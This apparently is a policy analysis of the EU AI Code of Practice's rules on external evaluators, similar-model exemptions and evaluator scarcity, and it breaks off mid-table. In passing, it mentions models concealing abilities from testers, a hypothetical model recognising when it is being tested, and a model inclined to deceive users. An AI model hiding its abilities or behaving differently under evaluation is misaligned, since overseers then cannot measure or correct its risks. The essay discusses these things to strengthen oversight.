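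The exemption for similar models became somewhat easier to use. Signatories may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The cut-off date for older comparison models moved from 2 May 2025 to the chapter's publication on 10 July, so models released in those ten weeks, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, could also serve as comparison models without first going through the Code's process.

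The example of a public call that would count towards showing a failed search now lasts 20 business days instead of two weeks. This matches the four weeks Soder and Oueslati had proposed, though it is unclear whether their proposal influenced the change. The appendix has no November start date, and evaluators can no longer qualify through recognition by the AI Office as an alternative. Small and medium-sized signatories may ask the Office for help.

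The access terms remained detailed and still use 20 business days as the example of an appropriate testing period. They no longer include the instruction to give the lowest sufficient level of access, but signatories must still consider the security risks of deeper access. Testing after release moved to a separate measure on post-market monitoring.

The chairs gave no specific reason for these last changes in their closing statement. They wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and "dealing with challenging legal constraints", but did not identify the constraints or the provisions they affected. Legal advice, pressure from providers or doubts about what evaluators could realistically do may explain the narrower task for outside evaluators, but the wording alone does not show which.

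## When must a signatory bring in external evaluators, and what follows from their findings?

Unless one of two exemptions applies, a signatory must have qualified external evaluators evaluate a systemic-risk model before placing it on the market, and in principle again whenever it repeats the full risk assessment. The signatory must consider their findings and tell the AI Office what difference they made, but it can still release the model if the evaluators have concerns.

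### The rule in Appendix 3.5

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter sets the requirements for model evaluations in the full risk assessment. Its last part, Appendix 3.5, covers external evaluators, whose tests come "in addition to internal model evaluations". A signatory therefore cannot outsource all its testing, or skip external evaluation because its own team is excellent.

The duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues require external evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk", in the singular, and a signatory repeats the analysis for each risk it has identified. A test of the model's hacking skills therefore does not cover biological weapons. If the signatory identifies a risk beyond the four specified ones, such as a threat to economic security, it needs external evaluators for that risk too, even if few established tests exist.

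The exemptions also apply risk by risk. A signatory needs no external evaluator for a given risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a safe reference model, or if the signatory searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. Under the Code, a model can therefore be exempt for harmful manipulation and still need outside testing for cyber offence. A short summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the first exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", which might be misread to mean that one comparison exempts the model for every risk.

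It is less clear how much external evaluators must do. Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum number of tests or evaluators, and the reporting rules refer to "at least one" evaluator, so a single organisation could be enough if it has expertise in every risk it tests. One narrow exercise, such as a two-day attempt to jailbreak the model (trick it into answering requests it should refuse), would be hard to defend because external tests must meet the same quality requirements as internal ones. But the provider still largely decides how much external testing to arrange between a token exercise and a complete second set of evaluations. The choices that concern Martino Lena, such as when to stop testing, therefore arise with external evaluators too. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing how providers should make them.

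The scope of the evaluators' task is also slightly uncertain. Under the final text, external evaluators need only conduct model evaluations. However, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited people to the AI Office's July 2026 workshop, described evaluators whom providers engage to evaluate models "and assess their systemic risks". That is closer to the March 2025 draft. It may just be loose wording, and an invitation cannot by itself enlarge the duty.

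### Before release, and again afterwards

The duty to bring in external evaluators is part of the full risk assessment, so they must finish their evaluation before the model goes on the market. The lighter tests that signatories run during development, many of them automated, need not follow any part of Appendix 3 or involve external evaluators. If one of these tests gives a worrying result, the signatory may have to begin a full assessment early, and Appendix 3.5 then applies.

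A company can therefore train a model and use it internally for months before any outsider tests it. The Code requires risks to be acceptable during development and internal use too, but it guarantees a full assessment only before release. This leaves a gap for loss-of-control risks, because a model running inside its developer's systems could cause harm there before it is released.

After release, a signatory must repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give several examples in Measure 7.6:

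- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance as undermining its justification has come about.
- The model has changed materially, which can happen simply because it gets more computing power per answer.
- Customers use the model in materially different ways or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New research has undermined the earlier tests or produced much better ones.

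Under the last example, every signatory may have to reassess models already on the market if a research group publishes a far better way of drawing out a model's hacking skills.

A signatory can skip the six-monthly reassessment of one of its most capable models in three cases: the model has not changed since the last report, a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range within a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

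The deadline for a new assessment depends on what prompted it. When the company deliberately changes a model, it must complete the assessment before the changed version reaches the market. After an incident or a discovery by researchers, it only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

The Code does not directly address whether external evaluators must return for each full assessment. Appendix 3 applies to every full assessment, so by default they must. However, a signatory need not duplicate parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". For example, if a company gives a released model a tool for running programs on remote servers, the old external results on cyber offence no longer describe what customers can do with the model, so the company needs new ones. An external test of whether the model helps people culture a virus may be as informative as before. The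 new version might also count as similarly safe to the old one, since the Code compares individual versions of a model.

The six-month cycle makes it harder for providers to rely on old results indefinitely. Unchanged models are exempt, so the cycle mainly affects models that providers keep altering, whose old results are least reliable. Still, the provider first judges what is "still appropriate", and the AI Office can only question that judgement afterwards.

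The Signatory Taskforce would be a natural place to settle how often external evaluators must be brought back. It discussed other parts of the safety chapter at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The Office's workshop two days earlier was about external evaluators, but the European Commission describes its subject as their qualifications and independence.

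### How good the external tests must be

Appendices 3.1 to 3.3 contain the quality requirements:

- **Internal validity:** the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself, without flaws such as too few trials or questions that the model saw in training.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to how the model would behave outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.
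- **Elicitation:** the testers use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out the model's full abilities and tendencies, even if the model conceals them.
- **Tests of safeguards:** the testers measure how well the provider's protections work, including against people who try to defeat them.

An evaluator might give a model 40 hacking tasks in a simulated company network and find that it completes ten. If faulty software made eight of the tasks impossible, the test lacks internal validity. If the simulated network had no security staff and real ones do, ten successes may exaggerate the danger, which is a problem of external validity. The score may also understate the danger because of poor elicitation, if the model could have completed 25 tasks with better tools and more time on each. Under the Code, testers should also match the tools and software that the model will have in ordinary use.

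The depth of the safeguard tests depends on how much the release decision relies on the safeguards. If a company argues that its model lacks the chemistry knowledge to help anyone build a weapon, its filters hardly matter to the decision. But if the company concedes that the model has this knowledge and relies on the filters to block dangerous answers, the whole case for release depends on them. The tests must include attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and must assess how likely the safeguards are to become less effective over time.

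A signatory must ensure that external tests meet these requirements, but it cannot supervise the testers as it would its own staff. Under the Code's definition of "independent external", the evaluator must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The signatory also needs express permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the test runs. In practice, it can choose competent evaluators, equip them well and object to their methods.

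Those objections may be sound, but a provider can also use them as an excuse to discount a result it dislikes. Reproducibility offers some protection against this, and one way to show it is to give the AI Office the test data, code and methods through a secure channel, so that someone other than the provider can check the result.

### What happens to the findings

When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must take into account the information from its risk analysis, including the external evaluations. It does not have to agree with the external evaluators, and no rule gives their findings priority over its own. Evaluators cannot block a release, and their findings do not bind the AI Office.

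External findings may have the most influence on the safety margin. Samwald and colleagues mention under-elicitation as one of the weaknesses the margin must allow for. If external evaluators get a model to do something that the company's own team could not, this is direct evidence of under-elicitation. The company could then hardly justify keeping the same margin, even if it disputed the details of the external test.

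A signatory can wait until it has seen external evaluators' findings before deciding how much weight to give them. Its framework must describe how input from outside actors such as governments affects the decision to proceed, but this requirement expressly excludes the results of independent external evaluations. The signatory may still say more in its framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a section on independent external assessors. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer.

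"Marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks could further weaken the effect of the findings. These clauses cover situations in which a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. A company might use one to go ahead despite an alarming external result. CADE reports that at the July 2026 Taskforce meeting, the AI Office insisted that signatories use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

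The firmest obligations concern reporting. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether and how the external evaluators' input informed the decision. The company may report that the input played no part, but it would still have to justify in detail why it accepted the risks. Under Measure 7.4, the company must explain why it chose each evaluator, referring to the Code's qualification criteria, or justify using none. It must also include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows and while leaving the evaluators in control of publication.

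The phrase "any available reports" does not require an evaluator to write one. A separate rule partly makes up for this by requiring the Model Report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how the testers obtained and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It can also later request a detailed description of the evaluations, which signatories must keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

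The Office may not have all of this on the day of release. If it considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can provide an interim Model Report first and deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding, including how any external findings influenced the decision. It can omit the evaluators' reports, the signatory's reasons for choosing those evaluators, and the justification for using none. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the Office learns why it had no external evaluation.

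### One model, four risks

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that is much better than its predecessor at programming and at working alone for long periods. The model also has a new voice mode, but its knowledge of biology, chemistry and nuclear physics has not improved.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the company compares the new model with the old one, concludes that the new model is similarly safe, and does not bring in external evaluators. It still runs its own tests.

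The company cannot draw the same conclusion about loss of control, because the model acts more independently, so it brings in an evaluator. The evaluator finds no attempt to escape oversight, but reports that the model often recognised when it was being tested. The company considers this, widens its safety margin slightly and judges the risk acceptable. The evaluator cannot stop the release, even if it thinks the margin is too small.

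A different outside team tests for cyber offence and gets the model to take over a simulated corporate network, which the company's own testers had failed to do. The result puts the model in a higher risk tier, and the company finds the risk unacceptable. It adds a system that detects and blocks suspicious activity, then repeats the assessment. The outside team's finding about the model's abilities is still valid, but nobody outside the company has tested the new system. The better reading of the rules is that the outside team should now attack that system too, because Appendix 3 requires safeguard tests. The company might reply that its own test is enough the second time.

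The voice mode creates new ways to manipulate people, so the exemption for similar models does not apply to harmful manipulation. The company advertises early for an evaluator with experience of spoken persuasion and finds nobody qualified. It may then rely on its own tests, but must account for the added uncertainty.

| Risk | Outcome | What the company must document |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Exempt as similar | Why the old model is a safe reference model and the new one is similarly safe or safer |
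| Loss of control | External evaluation | Why it chose the evaluator, what access and resources it provided, the results and any available report, and whether and how the findings informed the decision |
| Cyber offence | External evaluation | The same information as for loss of control, plus the new safeguard, its limitations and the results of the second round |
| Harmful manipulation | Search failed | How it searched, why it could not appoint anyone, and why the risk is acceptable despite the additional uncertainty |

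The wording of Measure 7.4 fits this mixed case badly. It requires a justification "if no independent external evaluator was involved", and this company used two. Read literally, the measure would let a signatory that had bought a single cyber evaluation say nothing about its failed search for a manipulation evaluator. A signatory relying on the exemption for similar models would still have to justify it, because Measure 7.3 separately requires that. The sensible reading is that signatories must justify the absence of an external evaluator for each risk, since Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk and this reading best fits the chapter's purpose.

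### Security reviewers and auditors

The Code also provides for outside security reviewers and auditors, but their work does not count towards Appendix 3.5. Security reviewers, under Appendix 4.5, examine whether the company's defences would stop somebody from stealing the model. Their work can include trying to break into the company's servers, but this does not test whether the model could break into other organisations' servers.

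A signatory needs regular independent security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate. A company with a strong security team may therefore be able to do without them, but it would still need external evaluators for its model. Reports from security reviewers go into the Model Report on the same terms as reports from external evaluators.

Measure 8.1 concerns who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. One of the four responsibilities it lists is assurance, which means telling the board or a similar body whether the company's ways of assessing and mitigating risk are adequate. Internal auditors can do this, with outside auditors "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal interpretation of the measure and a detailed checklist for providers, because this part of Commitment 8 most needs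 clarification.

An outside auditor could therefore look at more than an external evaluator has to. But the Code makes outside auditors optional, has them report to the company's board, and does not list their reports among those the Model Report must include.

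## When is a model similar enough to a safe one to be exempt?

A signatory may skip external evaluation of a risk if its new model adds no material risk compared with one that already counts as safe. Under Appendix 2 of the safety chapter, the older model must qualify as a "safe reference model" and the new one as a "similarly safe or safer model". The signatory applies this test itself and justifies the result in its Model Report.

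### The reference model

A reference model must have gone on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, or its provider must have completed the full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The signatory must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, meaning it knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and the tools and uses available to it. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

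A model from before July 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, can qualify as "safe" without any assessment under the Code, so "safe" is a loose term here. According to METR, Anthropic, as a precaution, treated Opus 4 as a model that might have reached a dangerous level of biological capability, and protected it accordingly. Opus 4 could still serve as a reference for biological risk, but largely because of those protections, so a later model would need safeguards that work at least as well.

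The Code's similarity test applies to single versions of a model, so a company that sells a standard version and another with looser filters for vetted security researchers has to compare each one with the safe model separately.

### The new model

The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- After going through the Code's process for identifying risks, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
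- The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

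Low scores are therefore not enough for an exemption. Suppose a company's new model scores the same as its reference model on every benchmark, but the company offers the reference model only through an API and plans to publish the new model's parameters for anyone to download. Users could strip the safeguards from the new model by training it further, which they could not do with the reference model, so the new model would probably not qualify.

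A signatory must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The margin applies to the benchmark scores, the known differences and the visibility condition. Uncertainty therefore counts against the exemption, although the Code gives no figure for how wide the margin should be.

### Three comparisons with one flagship

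Suppose a company has completed the full risk assessment for its flagship model, with external evaluators for every risk. The company wants to release three more models and compares each with the flagship on three benchmarks: questions about practical virology, 100 hacking tasks, and long projects that the model must finish without help. A real comparison would use several benchmarks for each risk, and all the scores are invented.

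| Benchmark (risk) | Flagship | Smaller version | Successor | Updated flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (biological) | 62% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| Hacking tasks (cyber offence) | 40% | 24% | 58% | 43% |
| Unaided projects (loss of control) | 30% | 18% | 30% | 28% |

The company has repeated the tests often enough to know each difference from the flagship to within about three points, except for the updated flagship's hacking score, because that model tried each hacking task only once.

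The smaller version scores well below the flagship on all three benchmarks. If it has the same safeguards and tools, and customers get it in the same way, it qualifies as similar enough for all three risks. The company would still have to consider harmful manipulation separately.

The successor, which the company has trained further on finding security flaws, solves 18 more of the 100 hacking tasks. That increase is too large to be measurement error or to count as minor, so the company needs external evaluators for cyber offence. It can still claim the exemption for the other two risks, provided the extra training has not changed the model in some other way that matters.

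The updated flagship is the borderline case. It scored three points higher at hacking, but with a single attempt at each of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move the score by that much. A standard calculation puts the true difference between about 7 points lower and 13 points higher. Under the wording, the margin of error itself must be negligible, so the company can't call the two models equal just because the difference falls within that margin. Allowing that would reward careless testing, because the fewer attempts a company makes, the larger the increase it could dismiss.

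A better approach is to decide in advance how large an increase would be harmless, then show that the true increase is smaller. Suppose the company can justify a limit of five points. It has the updated model attempt every task 25 times, as it did with the flagship, which reduces the uncertainty to about 2.7 points either way. If the score is now 41%, the true increase is probably below four points, and the model passes. If it is still 43%, the increase could be almost six points, so the company has to gather better evidence or bring in external evaluators for cyber offence.

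### Can a competitor's model serve as the reference?

Appendix 2 does not require the safe model to be the signatory's own, but the visibility condition excludes most competitors' models in practice. Visibility is assumed for models the signatory developed, and for any model about which it has everything it would need to do the full risk assessment itself, including the parameters. A company that can only prompt a rival's model and read its published documentation has far less than that.

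The word "assumed" leaves room for a signatory to try to show sufficient visibility in another way. It would then need a wider safety margin to account for what it does not know. It would also have to establish that the AI Office has received the rival's Model Report, unless the rival released its model before July 2025.

Models with published parameters are more promising references, especially for a company that builds on one. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the March 2025 draft, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work for derived models. The final text has no separate exemption for derived models, so a company that modifies an open model must pass the general test. The company may know little about the training data or the original developer's tests, and having the parameters is not enough to create the assumption of visibility.

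### Small increases that add up

A company could also try to use each exempt model as the reference for the next one. Suppose the flagship solves 40% of the hacking tasks and each new release solves two percentage points more than the last. With the same five-point limit and 2.7-point uncertainty, every release passes when the company compares it with its predecessor. After five releases the score is 50%, and no outsider has tested any of the five for cyber offence. If the company has to compare every release with the original flagship, the second release, at 44%, fails.

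Models released after July 2025 must have "completed" the full risk assessment to become references, so whether the Code allows the chain depends on what "completed" means. A company could argue that an exempt model has completed the assessment, because every model goes through it before release and external evaluation isn't required where the exemption applies.

The end of Appendix 2.2 supports the opposite reading. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the new model's full assessment, which implies that the exemption left that assessment incomplete. On this reading, an exempt model cannot become a reference for the same risk until the signatory has done the missing work. This is the better reading because it also fits the chapter's purpose of assessing risk, but the wording is too unclear to be sure that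 the AI Office or a court would adopt it.

Even if the chain were allowed, it could not continue indefinitely. The company must decide before each release whether the risk is acceptable under its own risk tiers, and a steadily rising score will eventually reach a higher tier. But the company defines the tiers and could make one wide enough to contain many small increases.

The stricter reading leaves another gap. A signatory that searched for external evaluators and found none has still completed the full assessment, because it did not rely on similarity to another model. Its model can therefore serve as a reference for the next one. If the next model is then exempted as similar, two generations of models could go without any external evaluation of the same risk.

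### What light benchmarks can miss

The benchmark condition is useful only if the benchmarks can detect differences between the two models. If the reference model and the new model both answer 98% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, the new model may still be much better at chemistry. The test is saturated, meaning it is too easy to measure further improvement.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that fixed benchmarks become obsolete as models advance and can miss unforeseen harms. It suggests reviewing safety benchmarks about every six months. It also describes tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control as early-stage, so equal scores are weaker evidence that two models are similarly safe on these risks than on cyber offence, where the tests are more mature.

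The Code partly addresses saturation by requiring benchmarks that are relevant and at least state of the art. A test that every recent model passes hardly meets that standard. However, METR cautions in its example framework that even good benchmark scores do not translate clearly into a capacity for real-world harm. The condition only requires comparing two models, which is easier than predicting harm, but the comparison still misleads if the benchmark measures the wrong skill.

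Another problem is that a quick test without tools or scaffolding can make two models look equally capable when they aren't. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, run programs, and try again after a mistake. For example, two models might each solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks when they have to answer in one go. With good scaffolding, the older one might reach 30% and the newer one 60%, because the newer model is better at learning from failed attempts.

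A benchmark can be short and cheap to run, but its result should not count if the model was tested without proper scaffolding. Samwald and colleagues require the benchmarks to follow Measure 3.2, so the Code's elicitation rules apply to them too. Testers must therefore allow for tools already used with similar models, unless the signatory can rule out similar use of its own model.

Better tools can also make the exemption easier to obtain. Suppose the flagship solved 40% of the hacking tasks when the company assessed it, but solves 55% a year later with improved scaffolding. A new model that solves 54% with the same scaffolding looks no more capable than the flagship. The comparison is fair, but the company accepted the flagship's risk based on the 40% score. The higher score may give the company reason to doubt that decision. If so, the flagship should not serve as a reference until the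 company reassesses it.

A model's tendencies are harder to compare than its abilities. Vanschoren points out that a model with unremarkable general scores can still have dangerous tendencies. A smaller version might, for example, be less able to deceive its users but more inclined to try. The condition on other differences covers this only if the signatory knows of the difference or has some other reason for concern. A company that tests less thoroughly will therefore face fewer obstacles to the exemption. The main safeguard is the signatory's duty to run its own rigorous tests.

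### What else the exemption removes

The exemption covers other duties besides external evaluation before release. Signatories must normally give external evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, but they don't have to do this for a risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer.

Under Measure 10.2, the signatory also need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model "is a similarly safe or safer model". The measure does not state that this must be true for every risk, but it makes more sense to read it that way. A model is similarly safe only with regard to a particular risk, and a finding about chemistry is a poor reason to publish nothing about cyberattacks. A company might still argue that one successful comparison is enough, since the exemption from six-monthly updates explicitly requires similarity for each risk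 and this one does not. If all of a signatory's models are similarly safe or safer, it does not have to publish a summary of its general framework.

It is less clear how far the signatory may also reduce its own testing. In METR's example framework, the hypothetical developer reserves the right to use "lighter-touch evaluations" for similar models and to simplify its reporting. Siméon Campos, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, also expects similar models to need very little specific work. The reference to "reduced parts" in Appendix 2.2 partly supports this view. But Appendix 3.5 waives only the external evaluations, and no rule exempts similar models from the internal ones in Appendix 3. It is safer for a signatory to run its internal tests in full and reuse earlier results only where they are still appropriate.

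### When a reference model loses its status

A reference model can lose its status when, for example, a serious incident or new research gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. For each model that was exempt because of it, the signatory must then, within six months, either find another reference model that supports the exemption or apply the whole Code, including any external evaluation it skipped.

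If researchers discovered on 1 March that a flagship model could design working cyberweapons, the company would have until 1 September to find another safe model to compare its smaller versions with, or to complete the work those versions had been exempted from. Six months should usually be long enough to find and engage an evaluator, but some models could be replaced in that time before anyone outside the company has tested them.

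Even during the six months, the company must restrict or withdraw a model, or add safeguards, if it finds the risks unacceptable. A serious incident involving a similar model is also a reason to update a Model Report, and Samwald and colleagues count reference models as similar. If the flagship turns out to be dangerous, there is reason for concern about any model the company has claimed closely resembles it.

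A company that relies on a competitor's model may learn of such problems late, because the competitor reports serious incidents to the authorities and the Code does not require it to tell other companies.

### Is the exemption justified?

The main argument for the exemption is that the Act and the Code both call for measures proportionate to the risk, and qualified evaluators are scarce. If evaluators spend four weeks on a small model that can do nothing its flagship cannot do, they have four fewer weeks to test something new. Campos gives the example of a company that trains models like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the effort can go into Opus.

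In a statement published with the European Commission's text, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years. Without an exemption of this kind, external evaluators would have to test many models that are well behind the most capable ones.

To decide which models should count as systemic-risk models, Vanschoren similarly recommends cheap screening for all models and expensive tests for those that exceed a threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. A multidisciplinary group of experts would set the threshold, and warning signs of manipulation or loss of control can lead to further tests even for a weak model. Under the Code, by contrast, the provider chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and decides whether an increase is minor.

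*GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to drafting the Code, criticises the exemption because models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. This partly misreads the Code, which does not exempt a model for similar architecture alone and requires the signatory to consider tools, safeguards and new routes to harm. But the point about use is sound. A smaller model that is no more persuasive than the flagship but costs a tenth as much to run could be the better choice for someone who wants to hold a million manipulative conversations. The company may not foresee that use before release, and afterwards it need not give external evaluators the access that might help them discover it.

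ALLAI also objects that providers decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. Under the exemption, a provider that accepts its flagship model under lenient criteria can then skip external evaluation for several similar models.

The treatment of older models is the hardest part to defend. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so a reference model from before July 2025 may have no Model Report. The rule was convenient when the Code was new and no model had completed its process. It matters less each year because the most capable models have surpassed those of mid-2025 and no longer qualify as similar to them. But the rule has no end date, and cheaper models with the abilities of a mid-2025 flagship can still benefit from it. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the summer of 2027 would be a natural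 time to end the rule.

The exemption saves much work with little loss of safety when the model is a smaller version of a flagship that outsiders have tested for the same risk. The case for it is much weaker when no outsider has tested the reference model either. The AI Office can reject the comparison, but it may receive the justification only after the model's release. Other outsiders have little chance to check it. They would also find it hard to tell from public documents how often signatories use the exemption, because signatories justify its use in reports to the AI Office and may not have to publish even a summary.

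## What if no qualified evaluator can be found, and how scarce are they?

A signatory that starts looking for external evaluators early and still fails to appoint anyone qualified may release its model without them. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. As of December 2026, specialist evaluators are scarce for every specified risk, and scarcest for harmful manipulation, so signatories could often have grounds to use this exemption.

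### What counts as a failed search

Under Appendix 3.5, the company must have made "early search efforts" and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days only as an example, so a company could instead write directly to every specialist it knows of. They do not define "early". The final wording also omits the references to good faith and best efforts in the chairs' earlier drafts.

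It is unclear whether the company must tell evaluators that it is searching or that it has chosen them. Either way, the purpose is probably to give evaluators enough notice to keep staff free.

The exemption applies when a signatory "fails to appoint" an evaluator, which can happen even when qualified teams exist. A team may decline the work, ask for more money than the company will pay, or be busy until after the planned release. The last case is the hardest because Appendix 3.5 does not settle whether a company that wants to release in June must wait for a suitable team that is not free until August. The company has a reasonable claim to go ahead if it began looking in February, but a poor one if it began in May, because an earlier search might have secured the team.

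The allowance for uncertainty has no formula either, but a company can estimate it from its own past evaluations. Suppose its staff get a new model to complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and its framework treats 40% as the start of an unacceptable risk tier. On its last two models, outside teams got scores 7 and 12 points higher than its staff did. With no outside team this time, the company should allow for a true figure of up to 42% and add safeguards before release. A company that has never used outside testers has no such record, so it should make an even larger allowance.

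### How early the search must start

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday 28 June 2027. Leaving public holidays aside, its schedule might look like this:

| Step | Time | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Public call for evaluators | 4 weeks | 8 March |
| Choosing among the applicants and notifying them | 2 weeks | 5 April |
| Contract, security checks and setting up access | 4 weeks | 19 April |
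| Testing | 4 weeks | 17 May |
| Weighing the results, deciding on release and finishing the Model Report | 2 weeks | 14 June |

Only the four weeks for the call and the four weeks for testing match figures in the Code, which gives both as examples. The other periods are assumptions, and a company with contracts ready to sign could shorten them. But sixteen weeks leaves no time to add safeguards and test again if the evaluators find something alarming.

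In early March the company may not have a finished model, but it can still describe the risks it expects and the expertise it needs. Measure 1.1 already requires its framework to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached, so it can hardly argue that its flagship model was unexpected.

Signatories reassess their most capable models every six months, which makes a separate search for evaluators each time even less practical. If each search and evaluation takes sixteen weeks in total, the company has about ten weeks between finishing one round and starting the next. A standing agreement with one or two evaluators for each risk would be easier for both sides.

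### Could a provider rely on scarcity indefinitely?

Appendix 3.5 sets no limit on how often a signatory may use the exemption. A company could in theory never have an outside test, as long as it searched again for a qualified evaluator for each full assessment and each risk, and allowed for the uncertainty each time.

The incentives are a little worrying because a failed search saves the company money and time and spares it any awkward findings. The company must write a justification and accept a wider safety margin, though it largely chooses how wide. The main protection is the rule that signatories must interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. Running the same unsuccessful call every six months on unchanged terms is hard to reconcile with that rule.

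The AI Office can also compare signatories' Model Reports. If three companies find evaluators for cyber offence in the same few months and a fourth does not, the fourth company's terms are a more likely explanation than a shortage. If all four fail to find evaluators, there is probably a shortage.

A company that wants to show good faith should keep a record of when its call opened, whom it approached and what they replied. It should also record the fee, testing time, access and publication rights it offered, since a call on terms that no independent tester would accept would be weak evidence of good faith. When it rejects a candidate, it should give a reason based on the Code's qualification criteria. Keeping the call open after release, and commissioning the test as soon as a team becomes free, would be even better evidence, though Appendix 3.5 does not require it.

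### How many evaluators are there?

Attendance at the AI Office's evaluation workshops is a poor measure of evaluation capacity. More than 70 organisations took part in December 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, a Danish version of its notice for a later event. Applicants had to submit abstracts of work they had already published, according to Werner's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* (2024). The topics included discrimination, privacy and disinformation as well as weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. An organisation could therefore attend because it had published a good paper on biased outputs, even if it could not test whether a model can attack a power grid.

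The European Commission reports that the Office selected 20 organisations for the July 2026 workshop and that experts from 19 of them took part. This does not show that the number of evaluators has fallen sharply since 2024, because the July workshop had a narrower subject and the Office chose whom to invite. The call for participants also accepted a record of "thought leadership" in AI governance, such as prominent white papers, instead of experience testing models, so some of the 19 may never have run an evaluation. Others may have had no staff to spare.

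The membership of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that develops standards for outside testing, gives another rough count of evaluators. The Forum has twelve member organisations, according to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. At least one member, the Center for Democracy & Technology, is an American advocacy group and not a test laboratory. Bak-Coleman also found the same names recurring on boards and elsewhere. For example, one METR board member previously advised Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman is concerned about independence, but the overlap also matters for capacity, because the twelve organisations may have fewer experienced people between them than their number suggests.

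Counting the evaluators for each risk requires knowing which risks each organisation works on. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. Apollo Research also works on loss of control, but it is partly a vendor, because the website that carries its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. By the end of 2025, the non-profit SecureBio had tested leading models for biological risk and the security company Irregular had tested them for cyber offence. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has worked on all four risks, and its American counterpart has tested models for biological and cyber risks.

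| Risk | Non-profits and research organisations | Companies | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | SecureBio | | UK, US |
| Loss of control | METR, Apollo Research | | UK |
| Cyber offence | | Irregular | UK, US |
| Harmful manipulation | | | UK |

This is a minimum. Consultancies and general testing companies could fill some of the gaps. Scale AI, a commercial supplier, announced in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that the American institute had engaged it. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). University groups develop many of the tests and can run experiments with human participants, but they are less suited to four weeks of confidential work at a time a company chooses, especially if the researchers also teach.

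Even the best-known evaluators are small. In November 2026, METR listed 27 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies. METR gives no standard turnaround time, so the Code's 20 business days is the most useful figure for how long the test itself takes.

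### How much work does the Code create?

Demand depends on how many signatories have systemic-risk models, how often they complete a full assessment, and how many of the risks are exempt. The table below gives three scenarios based on the chairs' range of 5 to 15 providers. It assumes that each external evaluation takes four people six weeks, with four weeks of testing and two of preparation and writing up, and that a full-time tester works 44 weeks a year.

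| Scenario | Providers | Full assessments per provider a year | Risks needing outside tests | Evaluations a year | Full-time testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 11 |
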